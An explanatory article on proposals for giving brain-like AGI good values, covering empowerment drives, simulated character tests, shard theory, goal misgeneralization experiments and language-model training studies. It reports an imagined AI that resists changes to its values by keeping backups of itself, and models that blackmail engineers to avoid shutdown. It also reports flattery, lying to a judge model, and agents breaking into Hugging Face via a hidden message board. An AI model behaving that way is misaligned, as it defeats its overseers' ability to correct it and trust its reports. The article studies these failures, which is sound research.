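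The agents would begin with two simple drives, curiosity and empowerment. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's own actions can affect what happens to it next. For example, suppose a robot on a tiled floor can stay still or move one tile in any of four directions. In the middle of the room, it can end up in five different places. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can end up in only three. In a locked cupboard, it stays in the same place whatever it chooses.

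Researchers measure empowerment in bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes, which is about 2.3 bits in the middle of the room, 1.6 in the corner and 0 in the cupboard. The outcomes must depend on the robot's actions. A robot on a platform that slides at random might end up in many places, but it has no empowerment if its actions don't affect where it ends up.

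An agent with this drive will tend to seek money, skills and allies without being given a list of things worth having, because they all increase what it can do later. Cannell thinks the drive explains most human ambition, and that AGI will need something similar because the real world rarely provides a reward for each useful step. He also thinks it is obviously dangerous on its own, since an agent that seeks only its own empowerment has no reason to respect anyone else's.

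Experience then has to supply a concern for others. Cannell thinks an agent's world model will easily come to represent what other agents want, because an agent that grows up among others has to predict what they will do. The difficulty is connecting that knowledge to the agent's own motives, which is the grounding problem that Byrnes tries to solve for Phoebe and Zoe.

Cannell proposes *correlation-guided proxy matching*. Suppose an innate circuit responds to crude signs of distress, such as crying. As the agent grows up, a pattern in its world model comes to represent another agent's need for help. The circuit and the pattern are often active at the same time, so the brain can use the correlation to find the pattern and attach a motive to it. The motive then responds to the pattern, which is more accurate than the circuit. The match has to happen at the right stage of a reasonably normal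 childhood, and Cannell cites imprinting as an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Byrnes thinks this idea is very much on the right track.

As a shortcut, designers could also raise one generation of agents, use inspection tools to find the part of each network that represents what others want, and build a trimmed copy of it into the next generation. As the new agents grew up, concern for others would gradually replace selfish empowerment. Cannell calls this transition the central difficulty of his plan.

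### Testing character in a simulated world

A simbox would be used to test agents as well as raise them. Human judges would watch the agents in situations where the agents' choices affected others, and score how closely each agent acted as those others would have wanted. The simplest simbox might be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might resemble Minecraft, and eventually they might be whole fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology.

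In the hardest test, an agent that has gained supreme power must choose either to give up its life to revive and empower all the other agents, or to keep its power forever while they stay dead. Designers could also ask the losing agents which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

The agents would never see their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. Religion could still distort the results, because an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges couldn't easily tell whether it was also kind. Cannell would therefore design worlds whose inhabitants either never come to believe in divine judgment or believe in gods who judge them by rules that have little to do with kindness. He admits that human history makes this look difficult.

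Even with the scores hidden, some pressure to impress the judges remains, because designers would keep the designs that scored well. After many rounds, they might have selected agents that merely look kind. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts, which would help if they understood them. Cannell also expects the scores to rise and fall as the agents grow up, since even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. Designers could therefore learn little from a single childhood score.

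Byrnes likes the idea of simulated tests and thinks researchers should start preparing them now. But he wants designers to have strong reasons to expect a good result before they run the test, whereas Cannell expects to rely mostly on trial and error. Byrnes worries that a design might produce agents that are kind in the simulation but unkind in reality. For instance, learning what a computer is might upset the concepts of an agent from a world without computers.

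Cannell replied that people born in AD 0 and people born in 2000 had very different childhoods, but that this had little effect on how well they were aligned with each other. The comparison fits his proposal, which is to test a design and then raise new agents from it. But it is less reassuring than he suggests, because many people in AD 0 accepted slavery.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagreed about what the finished agents should want. Cannell suggested that the agents could aim at other people's empowerment, because options are useful whatever a person's values are. Byrnes objected that people give up options to get what they want. Someone who settles in the corner of the tiled room with a good book has reduced her empowerment from 2.3 bits to 1.6, and an agent that cared only about her empowerment would want her back in the middle. Worse, it might want to change her so that she no longer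 cared for books.

In reply, Cannell proposed that the agent aim for people to be empowered in a particular year, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they spent that power afterward. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised. Cannell would also have the agent learn people's short-term wishes directly, which he thinks is much easier than learning their long-term ones. Byrnes suspects that with a good enough model of the short-term wishes, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or harmful.

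### How many drives do people have?

Cannell's plan is easier if most human motives grow out of curiosity and empowerment, and Byrnes thinks that many of them don't. They have argued about several cases:

| Motive | Cannell's explanation | Byrnes's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting status | Children discover that their parents' opinions affect what happens to them, and try to influence those opinions | An innate drive, stronger in some people than in others |
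| Revenge | Anger is innate, and revenge is what people plan while angry | An innate reaction, which people may follow even when it ruins their other goals |
| Play | Mostly curiosity and empowerment | An innate drive with its own expressions, such as laughter |
| Enjoying a river view | The view keeps changing and suggests places to explore | A crude brainstem detector for good habitats |

Byrnes argues that an animal can't safely learn by trial and error where to live, because the wrong place may kill it the first time. An innate liking for certain landscapes would solve this, and a fairly crude detector would be enough. Cannell thinks the information in a view better explains why people like it. Byrnes replies that after three years of looking at the same river with no boats on it, the view offers almost no information. They didn't settle this, and the pictures people choose for their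 walls are poor evidence for either explanation.

Cannell's best example is a chasing game that his dog and cat invented. At first the cat attacked as often as the dog, but it nearly always lost the wrestling, so it learned to run for safety and to ambush the dog from places where it could escape. A general dislike of being powerless explains this with fewer assumptions than a separate drive for every situation. Cannell acknowledges that it doesn't explain why neither animal bites hard or fully uses its claws. Byrnes has stronger evidence that play itself is innate, because rats without a cortex still play with one another.

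Byrnes points out that how strongly people want status varies with their genes and depends little on their family home. If people wanted status only because it was useful, he would expect them to want it about equally. Cannell replies that genes might change the balance between curiosity and the wish for control, and so affect how much status a child learns to want. We can't tell from twin studies which explanation is right.

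Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes once estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, and Cannell thought that reasonable. Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects about five separate innate social reactions, while Byrnes expects around 30. But they agree that a machine could be intelligent without any concern for others, and that this concern needs some circuitry of its own. If Cannell is right, designers have fewer drives to copy, but they still have to copy the drive behind concern for others, and nobody yet knows how to write it.

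### Values as a collection of shards

Turner, who had argued that the genome can't directly specify most human values, developed *shard theory* with Quintin Pope. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of their work, explains a person's learned values by their reinforcement circuitry and their experiences. Pope and Turner think the circuitry is simple, so experience must account for most of the detail in those values.

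*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, describes someone whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. A person has many shards, and each adds weight to some plans over others.

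Something similar seems to happen in the lamprey, a fish with a very simple brain. According to Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*, regions of its brain send competing bids for actions such as mating and fleeing, and the strongest bid wins. This makes it plausible that a brain could choose by bidding, although it doesn't show that human values form the way Pope and Turner say.

On this theory, the effect of a reward depends on what the learner was thinking when it arrived. Suppose one child shares a toy because a friend looks sad, and another does so because a parent is watching. Both get the same smile from the friend. The smile strengthens the first child's concern for sad friends and the second child's habit of checking who is watching. Each child is then more likely to think the same way next time, and the next smile strengthens that thought again, so small differences early in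 life could grow.

### A training plan for an AI that wants diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) turned this theory into a plan for building an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid arguments about what is good and concentrate on whether designers can give an AI a goal at all. The imagined AI kills everyone along the way, but that doesn't count as a failure in this exercise.

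The AI first learns to predict a huge collection of text, images and video in which diamonds appear more often than usual. It then learns to move a robot body by imitating people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. It should therefore have a concept of a diamond before it has any reason to want one. This order matters here as it did for the toy agent, which noticed smiles before it understood welfare.

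Next, the designers reward the AI for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, including a sapphire, five chairs and a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. In a later comment, Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 of these trials. The trials have to come early, while the AI is still too simple to know that it is in training. A more sophisticated AI might avoid the sapphire just to keep its designers from changing what it wants.

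These contrasts serve the same purpose as the forced smiles, but penalties can have odd effects. Suppose the toy agent's features are "diamond" and "shiny", and that every diamond it sees is shiny. If it gets a reward of 1 for a diamond and −1 for any other shiny object, the only weights that fit are 2 for diamonds and −1 for shininess. It would then value a dull, uncut diamond at 2 and a polished one at 1. Turner's AI would have a far more flexible network, but it too would need to see some dull diamonds in training.

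The designers also want the AI to prefer more diamonds to fewer. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so they reward the AI for taking it and penalize the safe choice.

Then the tasks get harder. The AI plays chess and solves mazes, and finds a diamond at the end of each task. Diamonds are the one thing all its rewards have in common, so Turner expects the diamond shard to grow most. He also expects the AI to develop a desire for power, an interest in games and a weaker wish for approval. He accepts these side effects as long as the diamond shard remains the strongest influence on the AI's decisions.

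Eventually the AI understands how training changes it. Because it wants diamonds, it avoids changes that would lead to fewer of them. It might keep backups of itself, try out each change on a copy, or briefly set its own learning rate to zero. Turner thinks it could avoid unwanted changes much better than people can, since it could read its own code and connections. It finally resolves the conflicts among its shards in what he calls a *values handshake*, which leaves it with a single stable set of goals, with diamonds as the most important.

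Designers would check the plan mainly in its early stages, when the AI is still weak. They could look inside the network to see whether its decisions depend on its concept of a diamond. They could also practise on smaller models, because Turner expects a larger model's early training to resemble a smaller one's.

### Would the diamond shard survive?

Byrnes's film-editing robot suggests one way the plan might fail: the AI could look for something that fools its own diamond detector. Turner thinks it wouldn't want to, and compares it to a person who values time with friends. She could look for a daydream that felt exactly like an evening with them, but the idea doesn't appeal to her because she knows she wouldn't be with them. Similarly, Turner thinks the AI would judge a plan to fool its detector by how many diamonds it expected to result.

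The disagreement comes partly from a difference between the designs. In Byrnes's version of LeCun's machine, the frozen network supplies the reward, so fooling it produces reward every time, and the critic learns to predict that. If Turner's plan works, his AI starts managing its own training before that kind of learning can change it very much.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose colleagues first posed the problem of building a diamond maximizer, doubted that Turner's proposal would work. He argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds would teach it to walk towards them but not to think. He said harder tasks would teach it to think but also give it goals that have little to do with diamonds. Turner replied that his chess games and mazes already require thought, and that he had always expected other goals to develop alongside the main one.

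Soares also expected the AI to end up with several values that only resembled the intended one, such as liking glittering things, stones cut in a certain style or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of the most likely ways for the plan to go wrong, but thought that fairly simple measures might prevent it.

Soares's deepest doubt was about what happens when the AI reflects on itself. People's values conflict, and small differences in how a person resolves a conflict can lead to very different conclusions. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a bomb that killed as many. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people, or that their reluctance to kill at close range was only squeamishness. Turner answered that if diamonds dominate the AI's decisions when it reflects, it will reject any resolution that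 leads to fewer diamonds.

That answer depends on which desires influence the decision. One reader pointed out that an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight can be strong even if the person doesn't value it on reflection. In an AI, the desires most closely tied to planning might have the most influence, and those could be the desires for power and knowledge. Turner's harder tasks would give the AI plenty of practice at wanting diamonds while planning, but this may not be enough.

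Turner's plan depends on the order of training mattering a good deal, but another reader questioned whether early training has such lasting effects. Each step of training changes a large network only slightly and strengthens everything in it that would have helped, including parts that lost out earlier. Very large networks might therefore depend less than small ones on the order of their experience. But they usually train on more data, which could restore the effect. The reader was very uncertain.

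Turner expects human values to be harder to instil than a love of diamonds, though not impossible. One reason is that the contrast trials are harder to run for human values. A designer can test whether an AI is attracted to diamonds or to shiny things by showing it a sapphire. To test whether an AI values honesty or only dislikes getting caught, the designer needs cases where the AI lies believing that nobody will find out, and has to know about each lie to penalize it.

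### Facts that would favour one design over another

LeCun's design makes the most sense if kindness depends on many specific drives and somebody has worked out what they are. If a few simple drives are enough, Cannell and Turner can leave more to experience. The findings on lonely mice and on Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents both suggest that kindness needs more machinery than Turner assumes. But both findings are also compatible with Cannell's view, since he would add a separate mechanism for altruism.

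Hinton's and Turner's proposals both rely on the AI to protect its own good values. Whether it can depends on how early it understands its own training. Suppose a version of the toy agent begins with a diamond weight of 1, and its designers then forget to reward it for the diamonds at the end of its tasks. After 20 tasks the weight is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An AI that only then learned to protect its values would preserve a weak interest in diamonds, along with whatever had replaced it. LeCun would instead lock the drives against change, but a machine whose learned values came to conflict with them might have a reason to break the lock.

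Cannell's plan depends on whether behavior in a simulation predicts behavior outside it. Suppose a thousand simulated victors all give up their lives to save the others. If the runs are independent, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such agents would choose otherwise. This is strong evidence about agents in the same kind of world, but more runs would not show how they would behave in a different one. The rats in the salt experiment also avoided the lever consistently until their bodies ran short of sodium.

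The same problem affects a reader's suggestion for improving Turner's plan. The reader would train a million AIs with slightly different innate rewards, see which came closest to valuing diamonds, and use the results to design the next million. This would reveal a lot about how drives and experience combine, but the reader noted that the AIs that seemed to improve might only have become better at lying.

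## What machine-learning experiments show about training environments

Programmers can test how training environments affect simple agents, though nobody can yet run the same test on a large number of brain-like AGIs. They keep an agent's reward the same, change its training environment, and observe what it does somewhere new. The toy agent calculation suggested that an agent can learn the wrong values even from a flawless reward if its experience never distinguishes the right goal from a wrong one. The best-known demonstration of this in a real neural network uses a video game.

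### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. Nothing else earned points, so the reward was exactly what the programmers intended.

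The trained agents reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, an agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline figure, a designer might have thought the agent had partly learned to pursue coins.

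Langosco's group also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins across the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

In a maze game, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. The mouse did better in ordinary mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

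The toy agent's update rule suggests why a few unusual levels can have a large effect. Suppose its two features are "coin" and "end of level", and ordinary levels have left both weights at 0.5. In each unusual level, the agent encounters the coin and the end separately, which removes a tenth of the remaining weight on the end. The ordinary levels in between don't restore that weight, because the agent already predicts their reward correctly. After 44 unusual levels, 99% of it is gone. If only one level in fifty is unusual, this takes 2,200 levels in all. Longer training can always make up for the rarity of unusual levels in this toy model, but it does so less reliably in real networks.

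The CoinRun agent was an actor-critic, so Langosco's group could also check what its value function had learned. Across 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher scores near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right instead of seeking the end wall that the critic valued. When the group let the agent pass through that wall, the critic's score was highest just before it, but the agent ran through and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

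Anyone who inspected only the value function would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. A brain-like AGI's behaviour might match its value function more closely, because it would use that function to choose plans, whereas this agent used its value function only during training.

All of these agents had stopped learning by the time the researchers tested them. An agent that kept learning would find no reward at an empty end wall and might lose interest in it, as the toy agent lost interest in smiles. The experiments don't show how long this would take, or what a more powerful agent might do in the meantime.

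### Choosing levels by regret

Langosco's group knew which mistake to expect and so knew which levels to add. The designers of an AGI would have to find the telling cases without knowing what their machine had wrongly learned to value. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to do this automatically. It relies on a quantity called *regret*:

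regret = best possible score in a level − the agent's score in that level

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that always goes to the cheese averages 1. Ordinary training optimizes the average score, so this small difference creates little pressure to turn the first mouse into the second. But in the hundredth maze, the corner-seeking mouse scores 0 when it could have scored 1, which gives it a regret of 1. A program that picks mazes for high regret would repeatedly pick mazes like that one, so the mouse would have to learn to go to the cheese.

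Picking the levels with the lowest scores would work less well. If walls cut the cheese off completely, every mouse scores 0 and has nothing to learn. The best possible score is also 0, so the regret is 0 and the program skips the level.

*Minimax regret* training looks for the agent with the smallest regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) when a program chooses levels to maximize that regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can go wrong if telling levels, which reveal the goal an agent has learned, are rare enough. If they make up 1% of training and the agent's average score can fall 0.01 short of the best, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can pass as well trained. With minimax regret training, an agent that comes within 0.01 of the best result will also average within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mixture of levels,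 even one made up entirely of telling levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the program can choose.

### What the search found and missed

Real programs can't check every level. Prioritized level replay, one of the programs the group used, keeps a list of levels with high regret. Sometimes it generates new levels and checks whether any belong on the list, and sometimes it trains the agent on levels already there and updates their regret. A more advanced program, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the listed levels and keeps the altered versions if the agent does badly on them.

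In three maze games, the researchers compared these programs with ordinary training on random levels, varying the share of telling levels from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of levels were telling. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower percentages.

In the second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training already worked when it lay elsewhere in 1% of levels. When such levels were rarer, much longer training helped only slightly. Longer training could make up for rare examples in the toy agent, but mostly not in these networks.

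In the third game, the mouse collected keys and scored only by opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests could show whether the mouse had come to value keys for themselves, because it would then waste time collecting keys it didn't need.

Here ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Calculating regret requires the best possible score in a level, and ACCEL used the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. With so few chests, the agent rarely did well by luck, so ACCEL underestimated how much better the agent could have done. When the researchers calculated the best possible scores exactly, ACCEL worked in all three games, even with only 1 telling level in 100,000. Nobody can calculate the best possible way to run a company or comfort a friend, so an AGI's designers would have to rely on estimates.

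If the training levels included no telling cases, the search usually had nothing to find, though ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes could create some. Designers therefore don't have to foresee every telling case, but their training world has to make such cases possible. To teach honesty this way, they would need situations in which the AGI could lie without any character in the simulation finding out, but the reward function would still detect the lie.

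Both the proofs and the experiments assume that the reward is right even in the rarest cases. If the toy agent with ideal weights and a smile detector for a reward function passes up a chance to force a smile, it gets a reward of 0 when the best possible reward is 1, so its regret is 1. A program that selected for regret would keep giving the agent such chances until it learned to force smiles. A better search would make a faulty reward function cause harm sooner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there.

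An AGI that kept learning would have less to unlearn after this kind of training if its reward function was sound, because it would already have encountered the cases that separate the intended goal from its substitutes. But the mice stopped learning after training, so the experiments can't show whether their improved goals would last.

### What a language model reads

Language models let researchers ask the same question about something closer to moral behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared kinds of training material to see which would stop this behaviour.

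They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on example conversations, then measured how often it took a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word:

| Extra training material | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
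| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last kind of material resembled the test least, because the person had to make the decision and the AI only gave advice. This material also improved the model's results on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test helped less outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

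The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the material, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The group also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. A large, well-made collection of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and showed how the AI character dealt with criticism or kept calm. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

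These figures are easy to overinterpret. The objective, predicting the next token, stayed the same throughout, but the text determines which token is correct, so changing the text also changes what the model has to do to succeed. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers could move the coin without changing what earned points.

One of the group's reinforcement-learning experiments more closely resembles CoinRun. In the original training, people made harmful requests in simple chats. The researchers kept the requests but added descriptions of tools available to the model, along with longer and more varied background instructions. The tools never helped with the task, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the dilemma tests when training included these altered chats. This small gain came from changing only the context of the requests.

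### Whether the lesson lasts

A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its upbringing, so it matters whether the effects of early training last through later training. Kutasov's group tested this by training a smaller model on the constitutional documents and then giving it reinforcement learning. The model kept its advantage over one that hadn't been trained on the documents, and both continued to improve.

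OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. A model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic chats and tasks, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did about as well as one trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

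The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. Their later training also differed. Kutasov's group chose reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which would reinforce what the documents had taught, whereas OpenAI's training in reasoning probably had less to do with behaviour towards people. If that difference explains the disagreement, early lessons last when later training rewards the same behaviour, much as Byrnes's argument about childhood would predict.

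Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their methods would make a model less likely to exploit faulty rewards if later reinforcement learning encouraged it to. They also warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations, so a good score can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

### Can a brain-like AGI learn values by reading?

Training on a few thousand stories can make a language model less likely to blackmail anyone, even though the model has nothing like hunger or loneliness. One might infer that values come mostly from training data, and that designers of a brain-like AGI should worry less about its innate drives and more about the data it learns from.

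Byrnes rejects the inference because of how language models get their abilities. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can in practice achieve impressive things only by searching for actions that meet its goals or by predicting what a skilled person would do and doing that. He thinks language models rely almost entirely on prediction and therefore pick up ordinary human decency along with human skills.

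He says brains can't learn this way. When a person predicts what a friend will say, she predicts a sound, but saying the words herself would require commands to her larynx. On this view, a brain-like AGI that read thousands of stories about kind AIs would become good at predicting kind AIs but, like the child who overhears a swearword, would copy them only if something made copying attractive.

The argument depends partly on how much language models still learn from imitation, now that developers also use a great deal of reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes points out that a model gets far more information from predicting every word of a text than from a single score at the end of a long task. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.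 He also notes that models still reason in fairly readable language, though reinforcement learning alone would do little to encourage this.

A reader objected that information is the wrong measure. The reader argued that most of what a model learns from text, such as which pastry a bakery is famous for, has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous, while a much smaller amount of information could change its goals. Byrnes largely agreed, but said that prediction also produces something like goals. A model trained only on text might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if it had tools, it could carry out the plan.

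Another possible objection is that models now do things no person has shown them how to do. In 2026, for instance, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Byrnes replies that mathematicians who already had the right background could quickly understand the solution. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself for up to three days. The distinction is reasonable but becomes harder to maintain as the models' discoveries get bigger.

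Byrnes also expects the influence of human text to wear off if language models ever become able to learn without limit. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to depend on which ideas got results. This selection would gradually replace what they had learned from people. A reader suggested that the models might instead imitate the way people learn, including their social instincts. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning process in between, at least for a subject that isn't in its training data.

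Nobody has run anything like the sealed-box experiment. If Byrnes is right about it, the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* show what reading can do for a model that mostly stops learning before its release, but provide little evidence about one that keeps learning afterward.

### Language models have rewards too

In a comment on Byrnes's essay *We need a field of reward function design*, a reader argued that text gives a language model many possible ways to behave and that rewards then select among them. Developers may, for example, have a second model judge answers against a written constitution and turn its judgment into a reward. They then have to decide what the judge should look for and what happens when it makes a mistake. The reader thought that many of these questions would be the same for a brain-like AGI, and that too few people were studying them for either kind of machine.

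Byrnes's own later work gives this view some support. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), he links each of the main training signals to a typical kind of misbehaviour:

| Training signal | Typical misbehaviour | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting text | Any human vice | Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o told users what they wanted to hear |
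| An automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests | Doing anything that passes the check | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Approval from another model | Tricking the judge | Models lie about their work on tasks that are too hard for the judge to assess |

He says that, as a rule of thumb, the more a developer relies on one of these signals, the more the model shows the misbehaviour associated with it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's behaviour comes nearly entirely from its data. He also fears that an AGI that wants approval too strongly would show the flattery in the second row.

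Byrnes still considers language models a poor guide to whether a brain-like AGI would be safe. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives the example of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to make sure that a file has no memory leaks. Claude Code usually won't delete everything in the file, even though an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes credits this common sense to imitation, so he wouldn't expect a brain-like AGI to have it by default. A brain-like AGI may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes that rewards cause in language models, without the restraint that those models learn from human text.

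The Hugging Face break-in also shows how a system can acquire new aims from an environment that nobody planned. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on an unauthorised board. A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the board was a shared memory that turned each agent's short-lived aim of finishing a task into a lasting plan to get the solutions. According to the reader, OpenAI did not notice the board for two and a half months.

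## Designing an upbringing for an AGI with social drives

Suppose a team has working code for Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, has left out the drives behind spite, and now has to decide what its young AGI will experience. Byrnes thinks it's too early to say, but he suspects that raising it in a human family would be impractical, and he would rather start by showing it a lot of YouTube videos.

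### Learning by watching

A girl can learn to share by interacting with people, as when she gives her brother a toy and he thanks her. She can also learn by watching him give a toy to somebody else. Byrnes considers watching more important than most people do. He suspects it could supply most of an AGI's social learning, though a small amount of interaction would still be necessary. Watching can be active, since the girl chooses where to look, guesses what her brother will do next, and can try the same thing herself when nobody is around.

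Byrnes draws on an argument that the anthropologist David Lancy makes in *Teaching*. After four reviews of research on childhood in other cultures, Lancy concludes that teaching is extremely rare outside modern societies, and that children learn mostly by watching, playing and helping. In one example from Taiwan, parents were surprised and amused when researchers asked how they taught their children. A two-year-old there was copying her mother by whittling bamboo with a 12-inch knife, and many six-year-olds used knives expertly. Praise is also rare or absent in such communities, according to Lancy's *Learning Without Lessons*, and a child hardly needs it if she can see for herself whether she has cut the bamboo properly.

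People can report more teaching in interviews than observers see. Among the Aka, who forage in the forests of central Africa, 81% of people in one survey named a parent as their teacher of common skills. A later researcher who watched Aka children saw teaching in only about 2% of the minutes he observed, even though he defined it very broadly. In a remote part of Papua New Guinea, parents unanimously told an anthropologist that they showed children how to do things step by step, but he never saw them do it. They had picked up the idea from their pastors' sermons.

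Other researchers think Lancy defines teaching too narrowly. *Learning What to Learn* argues that foragers' lack of formal instruction doesn't mean they rarely teach. Davis, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Studying childhood learning across cultures*, describe fieldwork in Fiji that supports both sides. Direct, classroom-style instruction was rare there, but adults considered teaching important and taught subtly during everyday life.

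The exceptions Lancy himself describes are awkward for Byrnes because many concern manners and sharing. Papel adults in West Africa give an infant a snack and immediately tell the infant to pass it on. Families in the Pacific islands drill children in polite speech from about the age of five. Lancy thinks children would eventually learn these things without help, and mentions six-year-olds in Samoa who recognised the marks of high rank though nobody had explained them.

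Lew-Levy, Lavi and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?*, reviewed 77 publications and found evidence that foragers actively teach social norms, beginning with sharing in infancy. Inuit adults, for example, playfully ask children questions that the children find threatening, then act out the consequences of different answers. Such teaching involves demanding interaction, whereas watching may be enough to learn a practical skill such as cutting bamboo. The designers of an AGI would care much more about how it learns social norms such as sharing.

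Even children who get no lessons live among people who react to them. A boy who grabs a playmate's food finds out at once what the playmate thinks of it. Lancy's evidence suggests that an AGI might not need a teacher, but no society has raised children who could only watch other people, so we can't tell from this evidence how little social interaction an AGI would need.

### What video can and cannot train

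Sympathy Reward requires the AGI to notice a person and recognise how that person feels. The AGI could do both while watching a film of a girl who opens a letter and bursts into tears. Byrnes would build the AGI's innate detectors for faces and voices with ordinary machine-learning methods, and would make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding. Without that reward, the AGI might ignore the girl and look at her wallpaper. He is inclined to tune the detectors to people and not to animals. He expects the AGI to treat animals well anyway because most people want that, at least when it requires no sacrifice from them.

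Approval Reward requires live people whose reactions depend on what the AGI does. The girl in the film can't be pleased with the AGI, because she doesn't know it exists, and a presenter who smiles into the camera will smile just as warmly whether the AGI was honest or lied. Byrnes suggests plain conversation, in which a person asks the AGI to solve a problem, the AGI solves it, and the person says "great!"

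Video could still prepare the AGI for these conversations by teaching it what tends to please people. Byrnes also thinks the pleasure of approval spreads from real reactions to imagined ones, which is why people can feel proud when they picture what a favourite celebrity would think of them. If the same happened in an AGI, a modest number of conversations might be enough to make it care about the approval of people it had only watched, though nobody knows how many it would take.

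### A week of video and seven months of talk

Byrnes has a practical reason to hope that the number is small. He estimates, from a rough comparison of hardware, that a brain-like AGI could run a thousand times faster than a person. A computer chip might take a step every half a billionth of a second, whereas he guesses that most operations in neurons are accurate to about five thousandths of a second, which makes the chip about ten million times faster. He then supposes that programmers are 10,000 times worse than the brain at splitting the work into parts that run at the same time, which leaves a factor of 1,000. Either number could be far off.

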